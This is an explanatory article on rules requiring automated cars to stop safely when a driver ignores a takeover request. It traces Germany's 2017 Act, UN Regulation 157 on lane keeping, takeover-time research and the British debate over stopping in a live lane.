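# Mandatory fallback to a minimal risk condition when a human does not take over

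## What happens when a system asks for help and nobody answers

A mandatory fallback to a minimal risk condition is a legal requirement that an automated system bring itself to a safe stop when the person who should take over does not. The requirement comes from road traffic, where some cars can drive themselves for part of a journey and then hand the driving back. Typically, a car in a motorway queue reaches the limit of what it can handle, warns the person in the driver's seat, gets no response and brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on. UNECE, the UN body that writes vehicle rules for many countries, adopted a regulation with such a requirement in June 2020. Germany and the EU have their own rules, and the UN added more general ones in 2026.

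An automated driving system performs the whole task of driving while it is active, which includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to what happens there. It does this only within limits set by the manufacturer, such as a type of road, a speed or a kind of weather, which engineers call the operational design domain. Cars routinely leave that domain, for example when a motorway ends or snow starts to fall, and occasionally a part breaks. Someone or something must then complete the driving task safely, which is called the fallback.

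### Who acts at the limit

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an association of engineers, and runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (automated driving wherever a human could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here, and you can tell them apart by who acts when the system reaches its limit.

At Level 2, the driver performs the fallback. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises throughout and remains the driver, so no handover is needed.

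At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain, and the driver may look away. The driver must take back control when the system asks them to, which is called a transition demand, or when the car has plainly broken down. Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on the safety of self-driving cars, corrects the common mistake of thinking that the driver must also spot objects that a working system has missed.

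If nobody takes over, a Level 4 system acts on its own. It does not need a human to take over within its operating area, because it can reach a safe stop by itself. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the newest edition of the standard, the short label for Level 4 is automated driving "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE International warns that these labels are not the definitions, but this one does reflect the relevant feature of Level 4.

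Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the system is guaranteed to reach a minimal risk condition when nobody takes over. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows the 2021 edition of the SAE standard, treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system that can do one can't necessarily do the other. For example, a car that can follow a lane with healthy sensors may be unable to cross to the shoulder after one of them has failed. A Level 3 car may still manage a safe stop by itself on some occasions. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, explained in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that such a car might pull over where there is a shoulder but would have nowhere to go if the failure happened on a bridge without one, so it stays at Level 3.

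The levels of driving automation describe what the design expects people to do, which can differ from what they actually do. In ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. A car's Level 3 label therefore reflects an assumption that somebody will take over when asked, and isn't evidence that they will.

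Level 3 is also rarer than the attention it gets suggests. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German Bundestag's research service, Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained approval for Level 3 systems in production cars, then announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand.

### One handover, step by step

The Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS), the subject of the 2020 UN regulation, provides the clearest example of a handover. It keeps a car in its lane in slow, dense motorway traffic. The British Department for Transport's consultation paper *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020) describes the steps of the handover in order.

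1. **The system detects a limit.** It can operate only while certain conditions hold: the driver sits belted in the seat, the sensors pass their self-check, and the road and weather are suitable. The end of any of these conditions is a limit, and so is a severe fault or the approaching edge of the operating domain. The driver's own absence counts too. The system checks regularly for signs of availability, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If it finds none, it first gives a warning and then treats the driver as unavailable.
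2. **It issues a transition demand.** The car's displays show the request, and if the driver was using the built-in infotainment screen, that screen cuts out.
3. **It escalates.** If the driver does not react within a few seconds, sounds and vibration (of the seat, for example) join the visual warning.
4. **It waits.** The car goes on driving itself in the meantime. The driver has at least ten seconds from the start of the demand.
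5. **It starts the minimal risk manoeuvre.** The hazard lights come on and the car slows down, at a limited rate unless there is an emergency, without leaving its lane.
6. **It reaches standstill.** The system switches itself off, and the car stays where it is with the hazard lights flashing.

Until the car has stopped, the driver can end this sequence by taking the wheel and paying attention to the road, which the system detects from gaze or head movement. After a severe fault, the transition demand and the manoeuvre begin together, so a driver who wants to take over has to do it while the car is already braking. The car records the time and cause of the demand and the time any manoeuvre began, so an investigator can later establish whether the request went out and whether the driver responded.

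Fairly weak evidence counts as a response. Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road show that a person is present and facing the right way, but not that they understand why the car is handing back control. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) notes a similar limit for Level 2 cars, where driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is elsewhere. The sequence therefore protects against a driver who does nothing, but it returns control to one who takes the wheel in confusion.

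### The manoeuvre and the condition in which it ends

The rules have separate names for steps 5 and 6, the minimal risk manoeuvre and the minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard on these stops for cars at Levels 3 to 5, defines the manoeuvre as what the automated driving system does, as its fallback, to reach the condition. The condition is the "stable, stopped" state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre is over quickly and can be judged by how smoothly the car brakes and whether it avoids others on the way. The condition lasts until somebody moves the car, so it should be judged mostly by where the car is standing.

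According to ISO, the aim of the manoeuvre is to stop in the safest achievable way, which need not be the fastest. The manoeuvre may break traffic rules, for instance by ending in a live lane, if that keeps the risk down. ISO also treats it as a last resort, and once it has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving by itself.

The end state depends on where the vehicle is and what has failed. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a British glossary entry, suggests that a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might do best to stop at once. According to the working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements drafted at the UN specify when a vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition but not how it gets there or the exact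 end state, though the drafters expect a full stop with the parking brake on.

In a post on the SAE definitions, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a problem that arises if the minimal risk condition is defined as the best state a system can reach with the abilities it has. Under that definition, a car that can only stop in its own lane always reaches its minimal risk condition by stopping there. But a system that always reaches the condition without a human is a Level 4 system. Every Level 3 car that brakes to a halt when its driver fails to respond would therefore become Level 4, and no Level 3 systems would be left.

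The post addresses this by splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is what this system can manage now, and the *expected* condition is what a working system should manage, given the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no system could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane satisfies both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may again have to stop in its lane, but because the system itself has failed. That stop is the attainable condition, but it falls short of the expected one because the shoulder was available and the car could still roll. On this reading, the expected condition is the same at Levels 3 and 4, but the human has to achieve it at Level 3 and the system at Level 4.

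The remedy depends on separating the driving system from the rest of the car, which is hard to do, according to the post. For example, it is unclear which side a brake actuator belongs to. The distinction is still useful for reading laws, because a car can satisfy a rule that requires "a minimal risk condition" without specifying which kind by making a stop that a competent driver would have avoided.

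Standards are inconsistent about what to call the stop a car makes when its driver does not take over. The SAE standard has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a vehicle function outside the automated driving system that brings the car to a controlled stop when a Level 3 driver fails for a prolonged time to take over. ISO copies that definition into its 2024 standard, yet the introduction lists a driver's failure to take over among the triggers of a minimal risk manoeuvre. The UN lane-keeping regulation also calls the stop a minimal risk manoeuvre. Whether the automated driving system or another vehicle function makes the stop matters to anyone deciding a car's level of automation.

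### Why standing still counts as safe

The idea that a failing machine should go to a known harmless condition is much older than automated cars. It belongs to functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with what control systems do when parts of them fail. IEC 61508 is the field's general standard for electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 26262 adapts its approach to road vehicles. Engineers in this field use the term "safe state" for, roughly, a condition in which the equipment no longer poses an unacceptable risk. They choose a safe state at the design stage for each dangerous failure they can foresee, so that nobody has to decide what is safe during the failure itself.

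The minimal risk condition is easy to choose for a metal press. The press can crush a hand only while it moves, so the designer makes the brake clamp when the power fails, and a false alarm just loses some production. A train is nearly as simple. Its brakes apply when the control pressure drops, and the signals keep other trains out of the stretch of track where it stands. Stopping is not always right, since a burning train should not stop in a tunnel if it can get out. But it usually works, because railway engineers built the surroundings to protect a stationary train.

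When a driver does not take over and the car stops in its lane, its own motion is no longer a danger, but it becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it. In 2020 the Department for Transport warned that stopping in the lane could cause congestion and raise the risk of a collision. It also pointed out that English law forbids stopping on a motorway carriageway except in cases such as a breakdown or illness. Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) run only in slow traffic, which reduces the problem because drivers can react to a stopped car more easily than they could at high speed. How safe a stop is therefore depends partly on the surrounding traffic, which the system does not control.

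An aircraft cannot stop in flight. If its automatic controls fail, a pilot or a backup system has to fly it until it lands. Engineers call a design that keeps working after a failure fail-operational. A car that must reach the shoulder after losing a sensor falls between the press and the aircraft. It can eventually stop, but it needs enough working equipment to get to a good place first. The Bundestag paper gives the roadside as its example of a Level 4 car's "safe state" (*sicherer Zustand*), which it equates with the German statutory term, the risk-minimal state.

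### A right to intervene and a duty to stop

Two kinds of rule are easy to confuse here, since both put a human and a stop in the same sentence.

The right to intervene means that the driver can brake, steer or switch the system off, and the manufacturer must ensure that the controls respond. UNECE includes this right in its Level 2 regulation, where the system assists "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time". The right has no effect until somebody uses it. A car that responds to every touch of the brake pedal but drives on at full speed when its driver faints still fully meets the requirement to let the driver intervene.

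The other kind of rule applies when the person does nothing. It requires the manufacturer to build a car that stops in that case, so a working pedal is not enough. The car must detect that nobody has responded, have a limit on how long it waits, and complete the stop without help. Somebody must also have decided beforehand where the stop should end. The lane-keeping sequence meets all four requirements.

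A rule requiring the car to stop does not determine who is legally driving, nor does a rule about who is driving determine whether the car must stop. Under the Level 2 regulation, the driver remains responsible at every moment, but the car must still come to a complete stop if the driver neither responds to the warnings nor takes control.

The driver's right to intervene also has limits. An Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS) may suppress the driver's input to avoid a collision. If the driver brakes without a hand on the wheel before the system has issued a transition demand, the system issues one instead of immediately returning to manual driving. The Department for Transport noted that a driver would not expect this.

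If nobody uses their right to stop a system, it continues whatever it was doing. Requiring the system to stop itself can also cause harm, because a car might wrongly detect that its driver is absent or stop in a dangerous place. A law can mention stopping but create only the right. The EU's AI Act raises this question because its provision on human oversight refers to a halt in a "safe state".

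## 2014 to 2017: the driver as the fallback

Germany's first law on cars that hand control back to the driver gave drivers the right to switch the system off and required them to take over when it prompted them. If they did not take over, the law did not require the car to do anything further.

The driver's right to switch off an automated system comes from an amendment to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which a UN working party agreed on in 2014. The convention requires drivers to be able to control their vehicle at all times, so it was doubtful whether a car could lawfully drive itself. Under the amendment, an automated system is compatible with the driver's control if it meets the UN's vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. Germany adopted the change through a law of 7 December 2016, according to the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag.

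The government then proposed to amend the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*) in a bill of 20 February 2017. According to the reinsurer Gen Re, the Bundestag passed it on 30 March, and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, consented on 12 May. The amending Act is dated 16 June 2017.

Lawmakers mainly wanted to settle whether a driver who looked away from the road in an automated car would be negligent if it crashed. According to the German federal government's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), an evaluation of the new rules, engineers were close to building cars that would let drivers do this, but it was unclear whether those drivers would be at fault. The Act resolves this by setting conditions for the car and the driver.

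### Six capabilities

The Act allows people to use a "highly or fully automated driving function" in the way its manufacturer intends. Under § 1a, as it appears in Haufe's *§§ 1*, a legal publisher's edition of the statute, the car's equipment must be able to:

1. drive the car once the driver has activated it, including steering and speed;
2. obey the traffic rules for drivers while it is driving;
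3. let the driver override it or switch it off at any time;
4. recognise when the driver needs to take the controls;
5. show the driver this need, by sight, sound, touch or another perceptible signal, "with sufficient time reserve" before it hands over control;
6. point out any use that goes against the manufacturer's system description.

The manufacturer must also make a binding declaration in the system description that the car meets these conditions.

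Item 5 is the transition demand. No item requires a safe stop, which is easy to miss because item 5 is worded as if there will always be a driver to take control. Its time reserve ends when the system hands over. On a literal reading, a car could warn its driver for twenty seconds, release the controls with nobody holding them and still have all six capabilities.

It is also unclear which cars the list covered. German engineers then used their own scale, on which "highly automated" matched SAE Level 3 and "fully automated" matched SAE Level 4. In 2021 the Bundesregierung still read the Act as covering both levels. In a draft bill of January 2026 it proposed replacing both terms with "automated", and in May of that year the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag took the view that §§ 1a and 1b cover only Level 3. If the older reading is right, the Act set the same conditions for cars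 that depend on a driver's return and cars that do not, so it did not require a Level 4 system to make the safe stop that distinguishes Level 4 from Level 3.

### A driver who may look away

§ 1b allows drivers to turn away from the traffic and the controls, but they must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit* (ready to perceive) so that they can resume control at any time. They must do so *unverzüglich* (without delay) when the system prompts them to, or when they notice, or ought to notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. A person who activates the system legally remains the driver while the car drives itself.

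The Act does not define "without delay" in seconds. The Bundesregierung explains it with a standard legal formula, "without culpable delay", and adds that each case needs its own assessment. This makes sense as a test of blame, which was the Act's purpose, but it is less useful for deciding what a car should do. A driver who has a stroke has not delayed culpably and so has probably not breached § 1b, but nobody is driving the car.

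The duty to notice obvious circumstances is also odd, because the Act allows the same driver to look away. During the legislative process, the Bundesrat pointed out that the meaning of "obvious" depends on how attentive the driver must still be. If drivers had to monitor the road throughout, a missed speed limit sign would be obvious. If they had to monitor it only some of the time, sudden snowfall would be. If they could turn away completely, it might take every warning light in the car flashing at once. The Bundesrat asked for examples in the statute, but the final text contains none.

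### What critics of the bill asked for

In the Bundesrat's opinion of 10 March 2017, reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017), the states supported a law on automated driving but wanted this bill thoroughly revised, partly because it shifted much of the remaining risk onto the driver. Several of their proposals concerned the handover.

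The Bundesrat considered "without delay" and "in good time" too vague and suggested that the minimum should be human reaction time, which it put at 1.5 to 2 seconds plus a safety margin. It suggested requiring cars to combine several kinds of warning, because a distracted driver might miss a single signal. It also wanted systems to warn in advance and complete the handover only after the driver had taken control.

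The last of these proposals comes closest to a safe stop. Under it, the system would have to keep driving until somebody took over. But the system issues a transition demand because it is about to reach a point beyond which it cannot drive, so if nobody takes over, the only safe course is to stop before that point. The Bundesrat did not draw this conclusion, and its opinion contains no rule for the case in which nobody takes over.

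Jürgen Bönninger, a vehicle inspection expert who ran the company FSD Fahrzeugsystemdaten, gave evidence at the Bundestag's hearing on 20 March. Bönninger (2017), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zur Drucksache des Bundestages 18/11300*, argued that the bill regulated only the driver's duties and did not specify what a driver was free to do. He feared that drivers would in effect have to keep supervising a system built to make supervision unnecessary. He also thought that no single takeover time could suit every situation, so his redraft gave the driver "a time appropriate to the situation" but banned activities that make a timely takeover impossible, such as sleeping or leaving the driver's seat.

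Parliament accepted part of this criticism. The bill had required only a "timely" warning, and Parliament changed this to a warning "with sufficient time reserve". It also added to § 1b an express right for drivers to turn away from driving. But it did not include the ban on sleeping, and cars may still use just one kind of warning.

All these proposals address failed handovers by improving the warning or defining the driver's duty more precisely. These changes make a failure less likely or make it easier to decide who was at fault, but they don't protect the people in and around the car if the driver still doesn't respond.

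### Why the Act has no safe stop

Germany made the driver the fallback partly because it had little power to write technical rules for cars, so the choice does not by itself show that lawmakers thought drivers would always return. EU law on type approval, the official check that a vehicle model meets the technical requirements, leaves member states no room to set their own requirements for cars and lorries, as the Bundesregierung notes. The directive in force in 2017 also excluded national rules on the equipment it covered. § 1a therefore applies only to driving functions that comply with an international regulation or have an exemption under EU type-approval law. In 2017 there was no international regulation for such functions, and the Bundesrat complained that the bill referred to rules nobody had seen.

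But this can't be the whole explanation. § 1a already required six technical capabilities for lawful use of the system, and it is hard to see why a seventh would have caused a new problem with EU law.

Engineers were also familiar with the idea. By the middle of 2017, a UN working group on automatic steering had drafted a rule that if the driver ignored a request, the system would start a manoeuvre to minimise risk four seconds after the request, with the hazard lights on. The draft did not specify where the car should end up. It was written for systems that a driver still had to supervise, not for Level 3, although the need for such a manoeuvre is surely greater when the driver is allowed to look away.

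General law provided some protection in the meantime. German product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by a product that lacks the safety people may reasonably expect. In a 2009 case about airbags, the Federal Court of Justice held that manufacturers must take the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible, if a proven solution is ready for mass production. A manufacturer whose car simply released the controls would have had trouble defending that design. But injured people could claim damages only after an accident, and manufacturers had to work out beforehand what kind of stop a court would expect.

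### What takeover experiments measured

What counts as a "sufficient time reserve" depends on how long people need to resume driving. Researchers usually study this by letting a real or simulated car drive itself while the participant does something else, then issuing a takeover request. The lead time is how long the participant has before the system reaches its limit, and the takeover time is how long the participant needs to resume driving.

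The German federal government's evaluation summarises several such experiments, some of which were available before the Act. In 2012 Damböck and colleagues varied the lead time in a driving simulator. With eight seconds' notice, participants performed about as well on average as people who had been driving manually. But takeover times varied widely between participants, and some made mistakes even with eight seconds. The researchers concluded that designers should add a safety buffer to whatever threshold they chose.

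In 2013, Petermann-Stock and colleagues ran a simulator study in which participants did more or less demanding side tasks in a motorway traffic jam and took over when a car ahead braked, without a fixed lead time. The researchers concluded that a system should keep driving for five to ten seconds after its request, and they recommended eight to ten seconds for takeovers that can be planned. They also found signs that people were still working out what was going on around them after taking the controls.

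These results make the Bundesrat's proposed minimum look far too low. A reaction time of 1.5 to 2 seconds is plausible for a driver who is already watching the road and has to brake. Someone who has been reading has to look up, understand the request, find the controls and take in the traffic, which the studies suggest takes several times as long.

The wide differences found between people also matter more than the average. If half of drivers need longer than the average time, a system that waits only that long will fail half of them. The lead time has to suit the slowest drivers the designer is willing to rely on, and some drivers will always be slower. The Bundesregierung expects handovers at Level 3 to be frequent, so rare failures would add up. As an invented example, if 100,000 cars each made one handover a day and 99.9% of drivers responded in time, 100 cars a day would still reach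 their limit with nobody driving. A good average therefore can't settle whether a car needs a safe stop.

In simulator experiments from 2019, Feldhütter and colleagues gave tired drivers either five or six seconds to take over before they reached an obstacle. With five seconds, participants touched the controls sooner but took over less well and braked too hard. A short reaction time can therefore indicate panic rather than readiness.

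Klamroth and colleagues found something similar on real motorways in 2020, using a "Wizard of Oz" car, which appears to drive itself while a hidden person controls it. As traffic became denser, people took over more quickly but no better, and they tended to steer less smoothly. Their eye movements showed that they did not check the mirrors or look over their shoulder adequately before or during the takeover. In 2015, Walch and colleagues had tested a warning that combined text, symbols and sound, and some participants still intervened before looking at the traffic.

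Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody and participants know that researchers are watching. They may be more relaxed than they would be on a road, or more alert because they expect something to happen. The studies therefore support a rough range of takeover times for an attentive adult better than they support an exact number of seconds. The UN later settled on ten seconds in its lane-keeping regulation.

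### Drivers who do not respond at all

More time or a louder warning helps a driver who is slow to take over, but an unconscious driver will not respond even after sixty seconds, and by then the car may have reached a stretch of road it cannot handle.

Takeover studies are poorly suited to measuring failures to take over. An average takeover time can include only people who took over, so participants who never respond must be left out or analysed separately. Researchers can make participants tired, but they cannot ethically induce a heart attack, and healthy volunteers are unlikely to have one by chance on a short drive.

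Sleep is the exception, because it is common enough to occur in experiments. Feldhütter ran simulator studies in which participants sat through long, monotonous Level 3 drives with nothing else to do. After about half an hour, nearly half of them were tired. About 25% were severely tired or briefly fell asleep. Tired participants handled the takeover worse than alert ones, braking too sharply, choosing poor paths and crashing more often. The Bundesregierung gives these shares without sample sizes, and the drives were designed to be dull, so the 25% does not estimate how many drivers would fall asleep in ordinary use. The studies do show that a driver can become unavailable within a single commute without illness or misconduct.

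Frey measured the same effect with brain-wave recordings on a test track in 2019, again with a Wizard of Oz car. On average, tiredness rose most after around 20 minutes when participants had no other activity.

Giving drivers an activity seems to limit tiredness. In 2015, Schömig and colleagues had tired participants in a simulator take up an engaging activity. Their tiredness stopped increasing, while it rose clearly among those without one. Frey also found a smaller increase with a motivating task. This is a point in favour of § 1b, because a driver who may read or watch a film is more likely to be awake when the request comes. But the same activity takes attention away from the traffic, so the driver will know less about what is happening on the road. The Act's "readiness to perceive" requires drivers to balance staying awake against paying attention to the traffic, and researchers have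 not yet defined that balance.

Bönninger's proposed ban on sleeping would deter someone from lying back for a nap, but these results also show that it would have little effect on a person who nods off while trying to stay awake. Collet and colleagues, whose 2019 work on monitoring drivers the evaluation also cites, list other ways in which a driver may be unable to take over: inattention, leaving the seat and sudden faintness. They recommend that cars monitor several signs of the driver's condition and warn the driver when it deteriorates. Monitoring can detect drowsiness while a warning may still wake the driver. If the driver suddenly collapses, monitoring can only establish that nobody is available, and the car still needs a way to respond.

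Section 1c of the Act called for an evaluation of how the rules worked in practice. When the government reported in April 2021, the authorities had not approved any car under § 1a, and the government knew of no manufacturer that had applied. It suggested that manufacturers had been waiting for an international regulation, which took effect only in January 2021. German officials had helped lead the drafting of that regulation with § 1a in mind, and it included the safe stop that the Act had left out.

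## 2018 to 2022: the lane-keeping regulation and the stop in the lane

In September 2018 the UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety published a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles, which gave recommendations but set no requirements for car makers. Another UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, adopted binding requirements for Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) on 24 June 2020.

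The original text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), took effect on 22 January 2021. It covered only passenger cars travelling at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Amendments from 2022, in force since 4 January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and changed where a car may stop, but kept the handover timings the same. The amended text is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023).

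### How the car checks on the driver

Under the simplest checks, the system must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or undoes the belt.

Establishing whether a seated driver could take over is harder. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It must immediately give a distinctive warning if it treats the driver as unavailable or can monitor fewer than two signs, for instance because something covers the driver's eyes. If the driver does not react suitably within 15 seconds of the warning, the system must issue a transition demand.

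If a driver loses consciousness just after giving two clear signs of being awake, the car can lawfully drive on for 55 seconds before it begins to stop. The 30-second window may have to run out first, followed by 15 seconds of warning and at least 10 seconds of transition demand. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 900 metres in that time. This is close to a worst case, because the system may treat the driver as unavailable sooner. The car is still driving itself within its limits, so the delay matters more to the unconscious driver than to the traffic.

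The manufacturer must justify its choice of signs with documented evidence, which a technical service (an independent testing body) assesses. The United Nations did not prescribe a particular camera or sensor, so two approved cars may produce different results for the same drowsy driver.

### The transition demand

How early the demand comes depends on its cause. The regulation distinguishes planned events, unplanned events and failures.

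A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route. The system must demand that the driver take over early enough that, if the driver does nothing, the car stops before that point. In 2017 the Bundesrat had instead asked for systems to keep driving until somebody took over.

An unplanned event is one that is likely to happen at some point but that the system cannot foresee on a particular journey. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects such an event, and the regulation does not guarantee that the car will stop before reaching it.

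A failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements also triggers an immediate demand. These failures can be fairly modest, such as the loss of one sensor.

The demand begins with a visual signal and at least one other kind, either a sound or something the driver can feel. The car also shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Germany's 2017 Act requires only one kind of signal. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and, unless the car is stationary, include something the driver can feel, such as vibration or a tug of the brakes.

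Meanwhile the system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because a queue has formed ahead. The only other exception is a braking jolt to alert the driver, which may bring the car to a halt if it was travelling below 20 km/h.

The driver has at least ten seconds to take over, and the regulation sets no deadline for starting the minimal risk manoeuvre (which it calls a "minimum risk manoeuvre"). For a planned event, the system must stop in time, which limits how long it can wait. For an unplanned event, only the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk limits the wait.

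### Severe failures and the stop itself

After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately. A severe failure of the vehicle is one that would also hamper a human driver, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A severe failure of the lane-keeping system is a very improbable fault in an essential component, such as its electronic control unit. Losing one sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures will trigger an immediate stop.

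In these cases the system may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements, though it must still aim to let the driver take over safely. This exception is hard to avoid, because a car that has lost part of its braking or computing power may be unable to follow the normal sequence, but it means the regulation's guarantees are weakest for the most serious failures.

During the manoeuvre the system aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for very short periods, for example to jolt the driver into reacting, or after a severe failure.

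Once the car has stopped, the hazard lights keep flashing until somebody turns them off by hand, and the car must not move again without manual input. To use the system again, the driver has to restart the engine (or, in an electric car, switch the car off and on) and then meet all the usual activation conditions, including a fastened belt, a successful self-check, a suitable road, and a deliberate press of the button. The restart prevents a driver from dozing through a stop and carrying on, but it takes only a few seconds, and there is no check on why the driver failed to respond.

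### How the driver takes back control

The driver can deactivate the system with its button, but the design must guard against accidental presses, for instance by requiring a double press. The driver must also be holding the steering wheel, because otherwise a passenger or a stray elbow could switch the system off while nobody was steering.

The driver can also deactivate the system by holding the wheel and turning it with enough force for long enough. The threshold varies with how attentive the driver seems to be. Braking or accelerating while holding the wheel also deactivates the system.

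During a transition demand or a minimal risk manoeuvre, the driver only needs to take hold of the wheel and appear attentive. Looking at the road or the mirrors counts as attention.

Braking alone does not deactivate the system. Under the amended text, the car slows when the driver brakes harder than the system, but the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand. This is defensible, since a driver who brakes in alarm may not have a hand on the wheel.

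After the driver takes over, the car must not switch automatically to a lesser assistance function that continues to steer or control speed. It may only fade out its steering support. This keeps the driver from taking a moving wheel as a sign that the car is still driving itself.

### The emergency manoeuvre

The regulation has a second kind of automatic braking, the emergency manoeuvre, which is easy to mistake for the safe stop. It responds to an imminent collision, whether or not a driver is available. The regulation defines a collision as imminent if the car could not avoid it by braking at less than 5 m/s².

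| | Minimal risk manoeuvre | Emergency manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The driver does not respond to a demand, or a severe failure occurs | A collision is imminent |
| Braking | Aims at no more than 4 m/s² | Up to full braking |
| Steering | Keeps to the lane, or moves to a safer stopping place if the car can | May swerve, and may cross the lane marking only if the sensors cover the front, sides and rear |
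| End | Standstill, or the driver takes over | The danger has passed, or the driver deactivates the system |
| Afterwards | The system switches off | The system goes on driving |

The driver's authority also differs between the two. In an ordinary handover, the regulation lets the driver take over as soon as there are signs of attention. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay deactivation until the danger has passed, in addition to suppressing driver input that would cause a collision.

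### How far the car travels before it stops

The distances follow from two simple formulas. At a constant speed *v*, a car covers *v × t* during a wait of *t* seconds. Braking at a constant rate *a* then takes a further *v² / 2a*. With a ten-second wait and braking at 4 m/s², the results are:

| Speed | During the wait | While braking | Total | Time to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m | 14 s |
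| 113 km/h (70 mph) | 313 m | 122 m | about 435 m | 18 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 524 m | 19 s |

Even at 130 km/h, the car covers most of the distance while waiting for the driver to take over. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so going from 60 to 130 km/h roughly doubles the distance covered during the wait but multiplies the braking distance by almost five. Braking at 2 m/s² takes twice the distance of braking at 4 m/s². The total distance is shorter if the system slows the car during the wait, as it may.

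The second-to-last column shows roughly how far ahead of a planned event the demand must begin. The sensors cannot give that much notice of an unplanned event. The original text required a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, which a car at 60 km/h covers in under three seconds. That is enough to stop for a stationary obstacle if the system immediately brakes at about 3 m/s², but far too little for a ten-second handover. The ten-second wait is therefore safe only if the system can handle whatever it meets during that time. Takeover-time studies had suggested that attentive people need most of the ten seconds.

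### The dispute over stopping in a live lane

Under the original regulation, the car could only stop in its own lane, because it was not allowed to change lanes. In its 2020 call for evidence, the Department for Transport noted that the regulation did not explicitly require rear-facing sensors. A car without them cannot detect traffic coming up behind it, so it cannot move safely to the hard shoulder and has to stop in its lane.

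In Britain the stop also affected whether the car counted as self-driving. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes insurers compensate the victims of crashes caused by an automated vehicle, if the government has listed it as one. To decide on the listing, officials proposed a "monitoring test". To pass it, a vehicle had to do the following without a human watching:

- comply with the traffic rules
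- avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid
- treat other road users with reasonable consideration
- avoid putting itself in a position where it would be the cause of a collision
- recognise when it is outside its operating domain

The Department thought that a stop in a live lane could breach the fourth criterion. If another car ran into the back of the stationary one, the safety function itself would have helped cause the crash.

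The Department wanted to make drivers more likely to respond. It proposed a new exception to the ban on stopping on a motorway for cases in which the system stopped unjustifiably, since it seemed unfair to prosecute a driver whose car had halted without warning. A driver who ignored a transition demand while able to respond would still commit the offence. The Department expected this to keep the manoeuvre as a fail-safe for rare cases, such as a driver who could not take over or a severe system failure.

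The threat of prosecution might persuade a driver who wants to finish an email, but like the German duty to take over, it can't affect someone who is asleep or unconscious.

The call for evidence drew 186 replies, 104 from individuals and 82 from organisations. In its April 2021 summary, the Department for Transport reported that 45% thought leaving the offence in place would give drivers enough incentive, while 24% disagreed. Some of those who disagreed said experience with driver assistance suggested that people would come to rely on the system too much. On the proposed exception, 41% were in favour and 35% were against. Those against mainly thought that drivers should always be responsible for preventing a stop in the lane. The replies are a better guide to the arguments than to how common each view is, because respondents chose to take part.

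Several respondents objected more fundamentally to the stop itself, arguing that a car that cannot change lanes and halts in traffic does not behave like a competent and careful driver. A recurring comment from organisations was that a vehicle must be able to reach a safe condition to count as automated. Other respondents wanted the car to warn surrounding drivers when it issued a transition demand and to call the emergency services if it stayed stationary for too long.

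In its reply to the Department for Transport, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a British charity, said that cars on sale could already change lanes with very little input from the driver. It asked why these systems couldn't also change lanes, or move to the hard shoulder, when they needed to stop. The charity agreed that drivers should not face prosecution for a stop they had no chance to prevent, but wanted no exemption for those who had ignored a transition demand.

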